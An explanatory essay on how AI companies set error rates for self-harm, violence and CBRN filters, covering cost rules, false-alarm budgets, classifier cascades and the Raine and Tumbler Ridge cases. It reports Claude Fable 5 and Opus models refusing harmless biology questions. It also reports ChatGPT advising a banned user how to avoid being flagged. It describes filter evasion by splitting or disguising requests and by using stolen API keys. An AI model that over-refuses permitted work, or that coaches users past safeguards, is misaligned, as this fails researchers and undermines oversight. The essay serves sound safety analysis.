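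OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about significant risk factors dating from several years before he started using it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued he had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, but the full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

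Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time* that the family later amended its complaint to accuse OpenAI of relaxing its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before the death.

These claims remain unresolved. The California courts have since combined several suits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in San Francisco, and the *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

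Child sexual abuse material is a harder counter-example in one respect, because a miss does harm immediately. A picture of real abuse is a record of a crime against a child, and each new viewer adds to the harm. Someone plotting a CBRN attack who gets one answer still has most of the work ahead. In a single exchange, more is therefore often at stake with this material than with CBRN information. A miss is also hard to undo in both cases, since removing a picture from one service doesn't remove the copies that people have saved.

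The total harm is still roughly additive. A thousand missed pictures are about a thousand grave harms, and a company that halves the number prevents a great deal of suffering. But the average harm is so high that nobody would call the remaining half acceptable. A company that assumes additive harms are tolerable will set the wrong threshold for this material.

### Third parties, correlation and the number of victims

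The weakest argument for the distinction is that ordinary failures mainly hurt the person using the product, while a CBRN attack kills people who had no part in the conversation. Harassment and child abuse material have always harmed third parties, and recent lawsuits concern killings. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports on a suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, who allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions before a murder-suicide.

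In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. About two dozen others were injured. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, according to one of the suits, OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account, but she opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have told the police, and the company disputes their version of how it decided not to.

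As in the Raine case, the filter appears to have worked on individual messages, but the company still failed to stop the person. Greenblatt's identity checks are meant to prevent second accounts like this one. Gun violence falls under ordinary moderation, but someone planning a shooting, like a CBRN plotter, has a plan, a reason to hide it, and victims who never used the product. Such a person probably needs far less advice, so it would be a mistake to count on them asking dozens of questions.

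The two practices differ somewhat more clearly in whether their misses are correlated. A random miss on a hateful post doesn't help the next person to post one. But self-harm filters can also fail in the same way for many people. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, according to Daily Journal. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Everyone who has long conversations with the same model is exposed to that weakness, and so many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week that it could affect a very large number of vulnerable people.

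Users in distress and attackers come to a safeguard's fault in different ways. A user in distress usually drifts into it, and many others will have conversations that end before it appears. An attacker with a jailbreak has chosen the fault because it works, and will keep using it until the project is done. That makes correlated misses more useful to an attacker, but it doesn't make them rare elsewhere. A company that tests self-harm safeguards only on short conversations would overlook a miss that recurs in long ones.

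The number of victims is the most convincing difference, but past attacks support it less than one might expect. A school shooting and a CBRN attack can kill similar numbers of people. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the sarin attack in Tokyo killed 14. The argument therefore depends on attacks that have not happened, such as the release of a virus that spreads from person to person.

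It also leaves open which kind of filter prevents more deaths on average. Suppose that failures in self-harm and violence filters contribute to 100 deaths a year. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would cause the same expected number of deaths per year if it had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Nobody currently knows whether the real probability is higher or lower, and the figure of 100 is also a guess.

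Two risks with the same average death toll can still require different precautions. If 100 people die in separate incidents over a year, the company has a chance to learn from the first few and change the product before the rest, though it may fail to, as the families suing OpenAI allege. An attack that kills a million people may come without any smaller failure to learn from, and a plotter whose jailbreak defeats the monitoring would trigger no alarms before the attack.

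## Setting tolerable error rates

A company can catch more harmful exchanges by lowering its filter's threshold, but it will also block more harmless ones. Decision theory has a simple rule for setting the threshold, based on the probability that an exchange is harmful, the harm of missing a harmful one, and the harm of blocking a harmless one. For a hateful post, a company can make a reasonable guess at both harms. For a CBRN weapon, the harm of a miss is so large and so uncertain that Anthropic's researchers start instead with the share of traffic they are willing to block.

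### The cost rule

Suppose an exchange has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the company blocks a harmless exchange, it causes a cost C_block, such as a student's wasted time. If it lets a harmful one through, the cost is C_miss. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

blocking: (1 − *p*) × C_block

letting through: *p* × C_miss

Blocking is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger than the first. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

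block when *p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The threshold for blocking depends only on how many times as bad a miss is as a wrong block. If they are equally bad, the company should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold is a 1/6 chance of harm, or 17%. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million.

The rule works only if *p* is a true probability. A classifier trained on a set in which half the examples are harmful will give scores that are far too high for live traffic, so the company first has to correct those scores for the base rate.

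A threshold of one in a million is extremely strict. In the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the average exchange already has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Suppose a million of the day's exchanges concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. If a filter catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, five remain among the nearly one million biology exchanges it lets through. That rate of about five in a million is above the threshold, so the company would have to block those exchanges too. The rule would therefore block nearly all biology unless the classifier could separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones much more finely.

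Anthropic came close to this policy with Claude Fable 5. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It had expected many false alarms. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, which would have kept it from every other user too.

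A blocked question went to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still got an answer. A wrong block therefore does less harm than a flat refusal, which justifies a lower threshold under the rule.

Anthropic has also been stricter with models it considers more dangerous. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic does not redirect biology questions from Claude Opus 5 to another model, because it considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Blocked users of its successor, Opus 5.5, see a notice that the model is more capable and therefore has stronger safeguards.

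### How much one answer changes

The simple rule charges the full cost of a catastrophe to every miss. But a single answer rarely decides whether a plotter finishes a weapon, and some plotters could have found the same help elsewhere. A better rule counts only the difference that the answer makes:

block when *p* > C_block / (C_block + *q* × L)

L is the loss from a catastrophe, and *q* is the increase in the probability of that catastrophe if the model answers a plotter's question instead of refusing it. Suppose one answer raises a plotter's chance of success by one in 100, but nine times out of ten the plotter would have found equally good help elsewhere. Then *q* is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. In the next table, L stays at a million times the loss from a wrong block, and only *q* changes.

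| Increase in the chance of catastrophe from one answer (*q*) | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Certain (the simple rule) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

An alarm from the invented CBRN filter has a 0.19% chance of being correct. The company should act on such an alarm if *q* is one in 1,000, but not if it is one in 10,000. Two experts who held these two estimates would therefore reach opposite decisions about the same filter, and nobody has measured *q*. It also depends on what else the filter blocks, because one more answer helps a plotter who already has all the others much more than one whose next question will be blocked.

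The ratio of a million to one is equally uncertain. If a wrong block costs a dollar's worth of someone's time, the ratio implies that the catastrophe costs only $1 million, which is far too low for an attack that kills many people. If the catastrophe costs $1 trillion instead, the threshold falls to about one in a billion, even with *q* at one in 1,000. But a block that delays work on a vaccine could cost far more than a dollar. Depending on which of these guesses a company accepts, the rule can support blocking nearly all biology or almost none of it.

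Anthropic lacked solid statistics on the risk, so in its 2025 safeguards report it set itself a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a requirement that safeguards work 100% of the time because the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures could outweigh their benefits. A year later it blocked almost all biology on Fable 5. A change in assessed risk helps explain the stricter policy. In 2025 the company could not rule out that its model gave significant uplift, while in 2026 it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give such uplift.

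### False-alarm budgets

A company using a false-alarm budget decides how much harmless traffic it is willing to block, then looks for the filter that stops the most attacks within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It doesn't require estimating how many people are plotting attacks or how much harm an attack would do.

Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of the classifiers they described in January 2026 so that each would refuse 0.1% of the traffic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, each classifier would refuse only the 100 with the highest scores. Holding the refusal rate constant lets researchers compare classifiers by how many attacks they miss, without giving an advantage to those that refuse more.

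The budget for false alarms has to be small because harmless users vastly outnumber malicious ones. Anthropic's 2025 paper lists a low false-alarm rate as a condition for using a filter, along with acceptable running costs and the ability to show an answer as the model writes it. The filter in that paper raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The filter that Anthropic tested in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of traffic and, according to Anthropic's summary, would add only about 1% to computing costs on a larger model.

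The company presents the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the 2026 paper also includes a new version of the older design, which had a refusal rate far below 0.38%.

| Filter | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|
| Older design, as reported in 2025 | 0.38 percentage points above the model alone |
| Older design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
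| Two-stage | 0.036% |
| Newest, with probe | 0.050% |

Compared with the rebuilt version, the newest filter cut refusals by about a third, but it refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Most of the well-known drop therefore didn't depend on the new design. The 2025 figure came from a filter that covered only chemical weapons and used different models and a different threshold, any of which could explain the difference. The newest filter's clearest advantage over the previous two is that it costs less to run.

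The table also shows that a budget set on one collection of conversations doesn't carry over exactly to another. The rebuilt older design and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other. A company has to check the refusal rate on live traffic, preferably with a shadow deployment, before the classifier affects any users.

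Rates per exchange also look much smaller than rates per conversation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes cybersecurity and other topics as well as biology. If each session had 20 exchanges and alarms occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the rate in the December test. If alarms tended to cluster in the same sessions, the rate per exchange could be higher.

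A budget still implies a judgement about how harmful a miss is compared with a wrong block. The invented CBRN filter blocks about 526 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it stops, so a company that accepts this acts as if a miss were at least 526 times as harmful as a wrong block. The figure for the invented self-harm filter is 14. About nine in ten of Meta's removals are correct, so the figure there is only a tenth, and an average removal would be worthwhile even if a wrong one did several times as much harm as leaving a violation up.

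These figures are averages across all alarms. Exchanges that score just above the threshold are less likely than the average alarm to be harmful, so blocking them implies an even higher ratio. A company can use the calculation to check its budget. If nobody there would defend the implied ratio, the threshold is in the wrong place.

### Where the false alarms fall

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but false alarms don't fall evenly. Suppose that biology makes up 1% of traffic and accounts for 80% of the false alarms. These shares are invented. The share of biology exchanges that the filter blocks is then:

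0.05% × 0.80 / 0.01 = 4%

The rate for all other questions is about 0.01%, so a biology question is roughly 400 times as likely to set off the filter. If alarms fell at random within biology, someone who asked 20 biology questions in a row would have only a 44% chance of avoiding a block, compared with 99.8% for someone who asked 20 questions about anything else. The company could report an excellent average rate without revealing this difference.

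In a 2025 test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of newly discovered jailbreaks. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought it could probably reverse the rise by training on more harmless advanced biology, but that would still leave the classifier flagging about 18% of these questions.

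Two filters with the same average refusal rate can also differ in how often they flag harmless scientific requests. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, Anthropic's linear probe flagged more of these requests than its other classifiers did. Too few WildChat conversations are about science for the average to reflect this difference.

Users of Fable 5 noticed this concentration right away. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from July about blocked questions on caterpillars and mitochondria. The physician Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which the model apparently refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. A notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

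Anthropic said the filter had a wide "safety margin" before the August retraining, meaning that it blocked a wide band of questions that were very likely harmless. The new classifier is supposed to distinguish harmless from dangerous questions better, which would let the company narrow the margin without missing more attacks. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful biology and on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The company gave no figure for misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% fall in alarms came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the update, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

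A small test from September shows the problem on a later model. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a laboratory method that uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst human cells in a patient's sample, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick, an expert in the method, scored its answer at 75%.

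Constantinides and Quick also complained that the filters on Claude's Opus models were erratic. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence of fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Scientists can't plan a long task around erratic blocking, which makes it worse for them than a strict but predictable rule. The inconsistency also suggests that some refusals did not improve safety.

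These accounts show that false alarms happen to real researchers, but not how often. People whose questions go through have no reason to post about it, and Constantinides and Quick describe only one question in detail.

False positives can also affect people outside biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page, warns that strings of encoded data, such as the identifiers programmers use to label versions of their code, can set off the CBRN filter because they resemble attempts to hide a request. The page also advises developers to rephrase requests to avoid biology and chemistry where their application doesn't need them. That advice is harmless for someone building a shopping assistant, but it doesn't help a biologist, whose work requires the subject.

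A company could limit the concentration of false positives by setting a second maximum block rate for the groups most affected. It might allow the filter to block 0.05% of all exchanges but no more than 1% of routine questions from a test set written by working biologists. If the filter exceeded the second limit, the company would have to improve the classifier or accept more misses, even if unrelated traffic kept the overall rate low.

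### Choosing errors in ordinary moderation

Large platforms have faced a version of this choice for years. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that moderation at such a scale will always involve error, so a platform has to decide what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error it prefers. Douek was partly concerned with accountability, because if a platform treats each mistake as an isolated accident, the public never gets to discuss the policy that made that kind of mistake likely.

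Meta announced such a policy in January 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two in every ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta would continue to scan automatically for illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report the post, and it would require more confidence before removing content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

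The cost rule supports using different thresholds for violations of different severity, but it doesn't show that Meta put the right violations in each group. The people harmed by a missed hateful post are often not the ones who benefit when the platform removes fewer posts by mistake. If the platform waits for reports, someone also has to see the post first, and that may be the person it attacks.

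Meta could at least see some of the results in its prevalence and precision figures, and it can reverse a change that goes badly. A company that relaxed its CBRN filter would probably get fewer complaints and see no attacks, whether or not the change was a mistake.

Self-harm fits the rule less neatly because a wrong refusal can itself hurt someone. A person who tells a chatbot that they want to die, and gets only a refusal, may feel rejected and stop looking for help. If that did as much harm as a bad answer, the threshold would be 50%, and the company would have to let through an exchange with a 40% chance of being harmful. No sensible company would want to take that risk or to turn the person away. Responding to the person without mentioning methods avoids much of both harms, but a filter that can only block or allow exchanges doesn't offer that option.

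A wrongly blocked biology question rarely endangers the person who asked it, but it may endanger other people. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't establish how much time they lost, but delays matter more during an outbreak than in a classroom.

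### The dispute over strict filters

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%.

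If these estimates are right, a strict filter is easy to defend. Lowering the yearly risk of 100,000 deaths by 1.1 percentage points would prevent 1,100 deaths a year on average. The experts judged the two measures together, so suppose that filters account for only a tenth of the reduction, or 110 deaths. The hypothetical CBRN filter produces about 18 million false alarms a year, roughly 166,000 for each death prevented. If each false alarm takes five minutes, preventing one death takes less than two years of one person's time. Even if there were ten such services and the true benefit were a tenth as large, the filters might still be worth having.

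Yet the inputs are opinions about an event that has never happened, and small probabilities are hard to judge. The experts' higher figure also depended on a condition that OpenAI's o3 had already met when the study came out. In the main test of the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with access to o3 and other models did no significantly better than an internet-only group. This result doesn't refute the forecast, which also covers more skilled people, but it is a reason to suspect that the fivefold increase is too high.

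Several experts who take biological attacks seriously doubt that AI is the best place to reduce the risk. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures have nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve more. In early 2026, when the article appeared, US law did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers were ordering. In 2017, scientists built a horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from DNA they bought for about $100,000.

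Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. This weakens the case for filters designed around a novice who needs constant help. A trained virologist needs fewer answers and can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. But Anthropic uses the same ambiguity to argue for a wider safety margin. It defended the Fable 5 filter on the grounds that capable attackers know how to disguise their intent.

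DNA screening might prevent more attacks, which is a good reason for governments to require it but a weaker reason for an AI company to relax its filter, because the company can't impose screening on DNA suppliers. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, also speaking to Transformer, favoured several imperfect layers of protection. He rejected the idea that a chatbot is no more useful than a search engine, since getting all the information in one answer is very different from trying to find the pieces. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much protection the AI layer adds and how much inconvenience to researchers that justifies.

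Open-weight models reduce the added protection. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's filters. Constantinides and Quick asked four of them their question, and all four answered. The best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, ten points more than Opus 5's. DeepSeek's cost five cents. A researcher or plotter whom Claude refuses can switch to one of these models in minutes. In the second version of the cost rule, this lowers *q* and raises the threshold.

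How far it lowers *q* depends on the task. The saponin question concerned a routine method, and Quick both wrote the question and graded the answers. Equal performance on that question doesn't show that open models are equally useful for making a weapon. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, the existence of weaker open models is a poor reason to unblock Fable 5's most dangerous answers, though a much better reason to unblock topics on which free models already do as well.

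A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 report defines harm as what AI adds compared with the tools attackers had in 2023. By that standard, an answer can be harmful even if a free model would give the same one today. This baseline is sensible for a rule that every developer should follow, because otherwise each could point to the others' models and none would filter. But it overstates how much a single company's filter will prevent this year, because attackers can use the alternatives available today.

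Filters can also slow research that protects people from disease. Anthropic gives two examples of how closely useful and dangerous work can overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. After a call from Nigeria's government, a researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help designing a vaccine against Lassa fever. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, the researcher asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. Often it couldn't, because someone planning an attack can write the same words.

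Companies and experts have drawn different conclusions from this overlap. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. Manheim, by contrast, suggested leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data entirely. The models would then be less useful for some research but very hard to misuse, and he suspected the trade-off was worth it. Unlike a filter, which a company can later loosen for vaccine researchers, this approach would leave the model unable to help anyone with the subject.

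## Deciding what follows an alarm and what follows a miss

A false alarm doesn't hurt a harmless user if it only triggers a second check, but it hurts them badly if it brings the police to their door. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one action may be far too high for another, so a company can't judge its filter until it has decided what to do with flagged exchanges.

### Removing, demoting and warning

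Platforms can remove a post, show it to fewer people or put a warning in front of it. The cost rule covers each of these actions if the harm of a miss, H, counts only in the share *s* that the action prevents. With C as the harm that the action does to a harmless post, acting is better than doing nothing when:

*p* > C / (C + *s* × H)

In the invented example below, a hateful post does 10 units of harm if the platform leaves it alone.

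| Action | Harm if the post is harmless | Share of harm prevented | Better than nothing above | Best of the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.5 | 30% | 14% | from 14% to 23% |
| Reduced reach | 2 | 80% | 20% | from 23% to 80% |
| Removal | 10 | 100% | 50% | above 80% |

If removal were the only option, the platform should remove any post that is more likely than not to be hateful. Once it can also reduce a post's reach, it should remove only posts that are at least 80% likely to be hateful.

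If the platform restored wrongly removed posts on appeal fast enough to halve the harm of a wrong removal, removal would become the best choice at 60%. But people can appeal only decisions they know about, and a platform that shows a post to fewer people may never tell the author.

Canadian politicians are debating this choice in Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, which would cover large social media platforms and AI chatbots. The bill would not require platforms to remove hate speech, though people expect them at least to stop recommending it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026) reports the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's objection that platforms anxious to avoid fines could suppress lawful but controversial posts,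 including by "shadow banning". A fine makes a miss more expensive for the company, while a false alarm still harms the person whose post is wrongly hidden, so a platform that considers only its own costs will hide too much.

### Answering a person in distress

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die needs an answer, so the usual response to a self-harm alarm is a supportive message with crisis contacts. Section 51 of Bill C-34, now before the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them interact with a human. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global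 policy promised that the company would direct users to local helplines when it knows their location (O'Leary, 2026).

The hypothetical self-harm filter from earlier raises about 14 false alarms for each correct one. If an alarm only displays a helpline number, the novelists, students and worried friends who don't need it can ignore it and carry on. If an alarm ended the conversation, the filter would be very annoying, and some of the people it cut off might be in distress that they hadn't expressed clearly. Section 51 does not specify how long the interruption must last.

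Showing the same message each time is a weak response to repeated alarms. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If the first few suggestions have no effect, the company needs to do something else, such as having a person read the conversation.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

With a CBRN filter, the mildest action is one the user never notices. In the filter that Anthropic described in January 2026, an alarm from the linear probe only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier. For every million exchanges, the steps are roughly these:

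1. The probe scores all one million while the model writes its answers.
2. About 945,000 stay below the probe's threshold and continue without any further check.
3. The other 55,000 (5.5%) go to the second classifier, a language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses about 500 exchanges (0.05%). The remaining 54,500 continue as normal.

Fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms therefore leads to a refusal. If the company refused everything the probe flagged, it would block 110 times as much traffic.

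The system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the second classifier's, weighted at 45%, both expressed as logits (the logarithm of the odds). If the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm and the classifier estimates 5%, the combined score corresponds to about 47%. Either one can raise or lower the result, which helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Most of the saving in computation comes from replacing the first classifier with a probe. In the previous two-stage version, the first classifier took about a third as much computation to run as the second and passed on about a tenth of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 100 units, the first stage took 33 and the second took 10, so screening used over three-quarters of the total. A probe uses almost no computation, so the new total is about 5.5 units, nearly all from the second stage. This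 is roughly an eighth of the earlier 43, which matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

The disadvantage is that the second classifier never scores a harmful exchange that the probe lets through. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is practical because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing time.

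OpenAI also uses two tiers, but the first only identifies the topic, which is easier than judging harm. Anthropic's paper quotes OpenAI's description of this tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content is related to biology. Only content related to biology goes on to a second check, which takes more compute. Someone who disguises a dangerous request as ordinary research is still asking about biology, so the request gets the second check.

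A topic filter is more vulnerable to someone who hides the subject. Anthropic's red-teamers got past its older filter by splitting a request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. Anthropic trained its first stage to look for such attempts directly. Each design handles a different disguise better, and the quoted rates don't show which one misses less.

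### Stopping an answer partway

A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it has to act before seeing the whole text. One alarm stops everything that follows, so a single odd word could cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic's researchers reduced this risk by training their probe on the average score over 16 tokens at a time. In live use, the probe keeps a running average, so the score has to stay high for a while before it triggers anything.

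They also had to deal with dangerous answers that start harmlessly. Two answers can open with the same sentences before only one of them becomes dangerous. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither the averaging nor the weighting.

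Stopping an answer halfway can still leave the user with the first half. In these tests, the researchers counted an attack as defeated if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, and acknowledged that this may understate how often attacks succeeded. A slur or a graphic description may do its harm before the alarm, but a long technical procedure is usually of little use without its later steps, so a late stop prevents more of the harm.

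### A weaker answer, or an exemption

A fallback model, like the one that takes over flagged biology questions from Claude Fable 5, makes false alarms less harmful. If a refusal does a student one unit of harm and a slightly worse answer does 0.2, the company can accept five times as many false alarms for the same total harm to users.

A plotter whose question goes to the weaker fallback model still receives whatever help that model can give, so the arrangement works best when the stronger model could contribute much more to a weapon. It also does little for a professional biologist, who may have chosen the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't do the work.

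Such users can apply for vetted access, which removes the real-time classifiers. Anthropic still monitors what these customers do, according to its 2025 safeguards report.

According to the report, an attacker could abuse the exemption by passing the vetting or by stealing an approved customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to Anthropic. A stolen key is more useful than most jailbreaks because it removes the filter without making the model's answers worse. Anthropic therefore sets security requirements for exempt customers and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and markets that sell them.

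A laboratory can also pass every check and still employ someone with bad intentions. Exempting an organisation of 200 people could give all 200 of them access, and checking the organisation reveals little about each person. Monitoring has to catch the misuse that vetting can't prevent, but an exempt laboratory's normal work looks much like the behaviour the monitoring is supposed to detect.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

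A single alarm is usually weak evidence about a person, so companies have human reviewers examine the case before deciding whether to ban the account or call the police. OpenAI had reviewers examine the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers also decided not to tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

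Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that the shooter had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. *Mother Jones* later reported that OpenAI had banned the account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

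OpenAI also told a local radio station that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. The test itself was more likely at fault than how they applied it. Requiring imminence makes sense for threats that the police must deal with immediately, but it excludes someone who is months from acting. It would suit CBRN weapons even less, since Anthropic expects a plot to take weeks or months. By the time a CBRN attack was imminent enough for a company to make a referral, the plotter would no longer need its model.

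The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her second account. *Mother Jones* reported that, on that account, ChatGPT advised her how to avoid being flagged again. A ban alone is therefore a weak response to a determined person, and they also learn from it that someone noticed them.

OpenAI's reviewers had only some of the relevant information. Castanet reports that police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Roblox, the gaming platform, also banned one of her accounts, which was linked to a simulated mall shooting. A referral might have allowed the police to connect the chats with what they already knew, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack. Reviewers who see only the conversations will always have to judge them without this kind of outside information.

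### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. Under the revised rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

If the rules changed before February, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases in time. It is unclear from the letter whether the version in force before the shooting would have covered this account. Either way, a company that loosens its criteria has a reason to review the people it has already banned. Canada's government asked for such a review after the attack, and OpenAI has since undertaken one. OpenAI also promised to reassess its detection thresholds periodically and to get better at detecting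 returning users. It is now in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute has been reviewing the company's practices.

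Governments have not settled on a legal duty to report. Eby wants a national standard for when AI companies must report. His attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the law professor Robert Diab argues that these changes are unnecessary because existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

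As introduced, the chatbot division of Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. A company would have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how often it notified them, and in what circumstances. It would disclose the circumstances only to the regulator and publish most of the rest. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* interprets this as relying on publicity instead of a duty to act.

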